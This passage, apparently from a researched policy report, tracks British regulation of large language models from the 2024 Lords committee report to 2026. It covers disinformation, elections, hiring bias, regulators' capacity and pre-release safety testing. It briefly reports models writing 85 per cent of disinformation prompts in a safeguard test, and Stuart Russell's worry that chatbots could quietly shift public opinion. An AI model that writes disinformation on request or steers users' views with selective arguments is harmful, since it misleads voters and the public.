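AI might reduce that remainder too. Jain said the industry expected a tool within about 18 months that could plan and run an entire influence campaign from a short instruction. Agents that operate fake accounts would replace some of the staff the Russian campaign had to pay. But an operator would still have to get past the platforms' defences and find people willing to read the posts. Generating text easily does little to help find readers, because when everyone can do it, each post has more competition for attention.

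Jain's other figure came from a test of safeguards. Logically had given publicly available models prompts based on a random sample of disinformation, and the models accepted 85 per cent of them. The committee reported this as safeguards stopping only 15 per cent. The test showed that the models would write the material, but not that anyone would believe it. A refusal would hardly matter for some of the most harmful messages. Jain's examples included telling voters that their polling station had moved, which a person could write in one sentence without AI.

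Phil Blunsom of Cohere was more worried about pictures and sound than about text. He told the same session that people do not inherently trust text the way they trust what they see or hear, and that the danger from text was mostly its scale. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, said she was "extremely worried" and wanted a public awareness campaign.

### Elections since the report

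The committee's worst case was a national election whose result remained disputed because of outside interference. Jain had described how a campaign might try to cause this by discouraging people from voting, spreading false practical information on election day, and afterwards claiming that the result had been stolen or hacked.

Britain held a general election on 4 July 2024, five months after the committee reported. Labour won a large majority, the Conservatives conceded and nobody seriously disputed the result. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) identified 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the campaign. It found no evidence that they had affected the result, but it did find other harms, including abuse of politicians and confusion about whether genuine material was real. This confusion is a problem for McLean's awareness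 campaign, because people who learn that any video may be fake can also start to dismiss real ones.

The landslide made the election an easy test, because sixteen deepfakes could hardly have changed the result and the losing side had little reason to contest it. CETaS also studied the US presidential election of November 2024 and again found no measurable effect, but warned that researchers had too little data on how such material affects real voters.

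Romania came much closer to the worst case. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a co-ordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. The allegations were more about networks of accounts and undeclared payments for promotion than about AI-generated content. Many of his supporters thought the annulment itself stole the election. The committee was therefore right that interference could leave a country arguing about whether an election was valid, but the Romanian case depended on distribution, which Jain's $1,000 does not pay for.

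### Persuasion by conversation

Russell told the committee in 2023 that AI systems talking to hundreds of millions of people might gradually shift their views, on climate change or China for example, without anyone noticing. This kind of influence would not need fake accounts or viral posts. At worst, he thought, countries might drift into a nuclear war without knowing why. The committee's paragraphs on disinformation do not cover this risk. They deal with false content, but a chatbot could shift opinion with arguments that are true but selective.

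Even a small effect from chatbots could matter in a national election. About 29 million people voted in Britain in 2024, so if chatbots changed the mind of one voter in a hundred on some policy, that would be roughly 290,000 people, though they would not necessarily vote differently. The influence would also be harder to spot than a viral deepfake, because the conversations are private and fact-checkers have no public post to examine.

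## Existing regulators, safety tests and standards

In its March 2023 White Paper, the government chose to rely on Britain's 90 or so existing regulators instead of a new AI authority. It reasoned that a medicines regulator, for example, would understand medical software better than a general body. Ministers gave the regulators five principles to apply, including fairness, transparency and a way for people to challenge decisions. They also promised support through "central functions", in which government teams would assess risks across sectors, look out for new ones and help regulators apply the principles consistently.

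The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported this design but doubted that the government was putting enough into it. The central teams were meant to handle problems that crossed regulators' boundaries. In November 2023, eight months after the White Paper, the regulators who gave evidence didn't know what had happened to these teams. The technology department later told the committee that the central functions had 23 staff. Ten evaluated risk, and the other 13 worked on analysis, co-ordination with regulators and delivery. That is about one person for every seven regulators. The committee said the slow progress reflected "prioritisation choices".

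### Who had the experts

The committee also asked ten regulators about their specialist staff. The answers from five of them show how much they varied.

| Regulator | Data scientists and similar experts | Staff on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (communications) | 60 | None dedicated, but more than 20 on related work |
| Information Commissioner's Office (data protection) | Not stated | 9 |
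| Equality and Human Rights Commission | 0 | 0 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | 2 | 1.5 |
| Bank of England, including its banking regulator | 82 | 1.5 |

The figures are not fully comparable. Most of the Bank's data scientists worked on monetary policy or in its banking regulator, so their number doesn't reliably show how well it could oversee AI. The zeros at the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) are harder to dismiss, because discrimination was one of the committee's main worries about LLMs.

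### How a hiring tool becomes biased

An LLM learns from text that people wrote, and a company can train it further on records of its own past decisions. If the company has mostly hired men as engineers, the model can learn to favour CVs that resemble those men's. Deleting each applicant's sex from the records doesn't solve this, because a career break or the name of a school may reveal it. A postcode can similarly act as a proxy for ethnicity in a credit decision.

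The committee acknowledged that employers and banks discriminated long before LLMs. But a popular hiring tool can affect more applicants than a prejudiced manager at one firm, because it can repeat the same error at every firm that buys it.

Missing data can do similar damage. In oral evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), EHRC chair Mary-Ann Stephenson said the tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63 per cent of those cases, the people had not permanently left. The data could miss someone who flew out and came home across the Irish land border. That error would mainly affect families in Northern Ireland, although nobody had intended to treat them differently.

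### Following a complaint

Suppose a woman applies for an engineering job and suspects that software rejected her because of her sex. The employer bought the software from a small company that built it on a large developer's LLM.

Someone who thinks an employer's software discriminated against her could start with the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), since the Equality Act covers employers. But in early 2024 the EHRC had no specialists who could examine the software, and the committee found that it had too little money to pursue legal remedies. It might also need information about the underlying LLM, which it would have to seek through the company between the employer and the LLM's developer. The committee thought it unclear how well that would work.

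The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could also take an interest, because a CV contains personal data. It had nine people working on AI governance and told the committee that it could act across the "entirety of the value chain". However, data protection law governs how the companies handled her information, so a finding that they had mishandled it would not by itself establish that the employer had discriminated against her.

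Either regulator would need evidence of a pattern, which one rejected applicant can't supply. An auditor could get this evidence by submitting several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex and comparing the scores. This requires access to the software and someone who knows how to test it. Regulators repeatedly told the committee that they lacked the expertise for technical audits, and some also lacked the power to demand information from developers. Their penalties also varied, so similar faults could have different consequences in different sectors.

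Even with proof of bias, it might be hard to decide who is liable. Zoë Webster of BT told the committee that companies like hers feared being held accountable for a model when they had "no idea what data it was trained on". Microsoft argued that developers could not reduce the risks of uses they knew little about. Both complaints are reasonable, and together they could leave the applicant with nobody to hold responsible. John McDermid, the safety engineer from York, said that in aviation the manufacturer is ultimately liable unless the customer has made a mistake, such as faulty maintenance. He did not think LLMs were directly comparable, but said they were "far too complex to transfer liability to the user".

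Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the White Paper concentrated on how organisations use AI and left regulators with limited capacity to deal with problems at their source, among the developers. For example, if an LLM was biased, a regulator could correct each employer that used it without fixing the LLM itself.

### Powers, standards and purchasing

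The committee's remedies match the obstacles in this example fairly closely. It asked the government to give the main regulators the same powers to gather information and carry out audits, with penalties large enough to deter serious wrongdoing. It wanted the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to review liability along the whole chain from developer to user. It also wanted the government's register of AI risks to cover societal harms such as bias, and wanted civil society groups to help decide what the register included.

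The committee proposed accredited standards to define good practice and accredited private auditors to check that companies followed them. It did not expect regulators to inspect every model themselves. With this system in place, an employer could buy a certified hiring tool with more confidence, and a court would have a clearer idea of what a careful developer should have done. Government departments could require compliance from companies that bid for relevant contracts. That would give suppliers a reason to act early, though it would have less influence on a company that sold only to private employers.

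It is difficult to write a standard for bias. Say that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would shortlist those 80 people. An auditor who checked its accuracy would approve it, but one who compared shortlisting rates would find that the rate for women was only 60 per cent of the rate for men. To shortlist 40 of each, the tool would have to leave out ten qualified men and include ten unqualified women. The standard must specify which measure to use, and engineers can't settle that by testing. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face told the committee that complex social issues were "frankly impossible" to quantify or evaluate robustly.

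The committee also compared private auditing with auditing in finance, where companies usually pay the firms that check their accounts, so an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Regulators with the skill to run their own audits would help prevent the "tick-box exercises" that the committee warned against.

### Tests before release

The committee wanted the government to be able to act before the most powerful models harmed anyone. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2023 to give the government early access to their models. The committee thought it naïve to rely on such promises for long. The upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023 had shown that a company's leaders could change suddenly, and the government had no testing agreements with Chinese developers.

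The committee proposed mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models but did not settle which models those were. A developer knows a model's size, cost and computing power early on, so rules based on these are fairly simple to apply. But they are indirect measures of danger. As training methods improve, a cheaper model can match an older, larger one and still fall below a fixed threshold. A model's capabilities are a better guide, but they have to be tested, which makes them hard to use for deciding which models need testing. The committee preferred a combination of measures, which the AI Safety Institute would develop with industry, regulators and civil society and revise as the technology changed.

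Setting a pass mark would also be hard. Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, said that no AI test yet came close even to the first stage of a drug trial. Adriano Koshiyama, who runs the AI auditing firm Holistic AI, also expected a pass rate to be hard to agree on. One complication was that developers might have the skills to build safeguards while their customers faced most of the consequences of failure.

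Developers would have to share their results with the government. Ministers could then order changes to a model, suspend its release, recall it from the market or tell websites to take it down. A recall would not reach copies of a model that people had already downloaded, and Google DeepMind told the committee that this kind of spread was "irreversible". For openly available models, the government would therefore need to use its powers before release. This is harder because the committee also insisted that the tests must not create undue barriers for open developers.

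### Too early for a law?

The committee's mandatory tests would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament. Ministers need legal authority to forbid a company to release a product, and the committee had found no existing power suited to LLMs. Yet a chapter earlier it had concluded that "extensive primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs" was not appropriate, saying that the technology was too new and a bad law might stifle innovation.

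The word "extensive" makes the committee's two recommendations compatible. Parliament could pass a short Act that applied to a few developers and let the Institute update the technical measures. The committee didn't say this explicitly, but it is the most natural reading. Uncertainty is also a better argument against detailed rules, which soon go out of date, than against an emergency power that ministers might never use.

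An order to suspend a release could still cost a company far more than ordinary regulation, and officials would base it on tests that the committee's witnesses considered immature.

Those witnesses also disagreed about timing. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, wanted legislators to start early and thought medicine and aviation showed that they could regulate complicated technology. Rachel Coldicutt of the consultancy Careful Industries warned that quick rules might be bad ones, but that if legislators waited until the harms were obvious, companies would already have built their businesses around the practices that caused them.

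### Two governments reply

The UK Government published *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* on 2 May 2024. The technology secretary, Donelan (2024), agreed that it was too early for a law aimed solely at LLMs. She accepted that voluntary measures would eventually not be enough and that binding rules for the most capable systems would follow, but refused to "rush to regulate" before the government understood the risks better.

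Donelan's reply was strongest on liability. The government's early findings supported BT's evidence to the committee that businesses using AI could be "on the hook" for risks that began with the developer. She said the government was engaging legal experts to review the problem, but she did not promise a Law Commission review. The risk register would cover bias and misuse as well as catastrophes.

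The government allocated £10 million to improve regulators' skills. Split equally among 90 bodies, that would be about £111,000 each, perhaps enough for one or two specialists for a year. Donelan said the money would not fix everything and promised a review of gaps in regulators' powers.

Stowell (2024) answered the same day. She welcomed the work on safety tests and spent much of her letter on copyright. She was disappointed that the government had not done more to guard against regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over the rules that govern them. She thought that asking outside experts to declare their interests was not enough as officials came to depend on them to write standards. She did not press Donelan on whether the tests would be mandatory, or on regulators' staffing and powers.

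Labour was in government by the time of the House of Lords debate in November, where Lord Vallance promised legislation that would place binding requirements on the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models and put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. But on mandatory safety testing, he said the voluntary model was "the correct one" because it had made large companies want to work with the Institute.

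The two positions are compatible if the binding rules covered something other than testing, but Vallance did not say what. He also said the law would focus on the systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". A witness in a later UK Parliament transcript complained that such a narrow law would do little about recent systems such as ChatGPT. The law would also have done little for the rejected engineer, because Vallance left the use of AI in particular sectors to existing regulators.

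### Regulators in 2026

Two years after Vallance's promise, Parliament has not passed the law he described. Regulators have gained some capacity, but unevenly. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing on 4 February 2026, Ofcom said it had about 60 experts in AI and machine learning, roughly as many as it had reported to Stowell's committee. The ICO was about to gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses, which would help it investigate a hiring tool.

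The EHRC was still the weak point. Its budget had not risen since 2012, when it was set at £17.1 million, although it expected a small increase in the coming year. Stephenson described this as a 35 per cent cut over ten years. According to Local Government Lawyer, the commission had earlier said that it needed extra resources to apply the White Paper's principles and that the government had provided none.

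Computer Weekly counted at least 13 British regulators with responsibilities for AI but none dedicated to it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specialist regulator. None of the three regulators at the hearing could refuse approval to a new AI product.

Andrew Breeze of Ofcom partly defended the existing system. He asked whether AI was closer to a drug or to electricity, a general-purpose technology that governments mostly regulate through its uses. He said Ofcom understood its own sectors well and would want any co-ordinating body to delegate work to it, but he acknowledged the gap in its powers over some chatbots. Stephenson thought ministers should first give existing regulators enough money to do their work and co-operate with one another.

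The electricity comparison works reasonably well for the hiring tool, since employment law already restricts what an employer may do, but less well for a model that is dangerous before anyone has put it to a particular use.

### The power to stop a model

That problem came up in the Lords on 16 June 2026. The US government had just made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, giving the company less than 90 minutes, according to one peer. Another peer asked for the AI Security Institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches in Britain. The minister replied, according to Hansard, that sector regulators were "best placed to know what those risks are". No sector regulator decides whether a general-purpose model should be released, so the reply does not address the peer's request, though it is a fair defence of how Britain regulates AI in hospitals or banks.

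In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the law "patchy and confused". The committee wanted an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It said developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deployed their systems. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the committee's 20 recommendations included a duty on developers themselves to look for and prevent harm.

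By October ministers sounded more willing to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised new laws "wherever necessary". Narayan also recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed inspectors, and then only four for thousands of mills. The EHRC seems similarly under-resourced.

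The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said on the same day that the government would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. Ministers then tabled a clause that went further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would let the government inspect AI companies, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company or data centre relied on its model. The clause resembles the committee's mandatory tests, but it applies to developers whose models are used in essential services and would be of little use to a job applicant.

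Smith objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause and that Britain depends on foreign models. She cited research which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Britain had no general AI law, so its delays must have had other causes. The four-percentage-point gap is at most a rough indication of how many more releases stricter rules might delay or prevent.

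On 17 November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described the Institute's dependence on companies' goodwill. The Institute still had no legal power to make them share their models. The paper credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, which supports Vallance's claim that voluntary access can work. But the Institute cannot insist when a company declines to co-operate or disagrees with its findings.

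A day later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They included no requirement for safety evidence before release, no power to halt deployment, and inadequate liability rules. In February 2024, Stowell's committee had asked the previous government to deal with all three.
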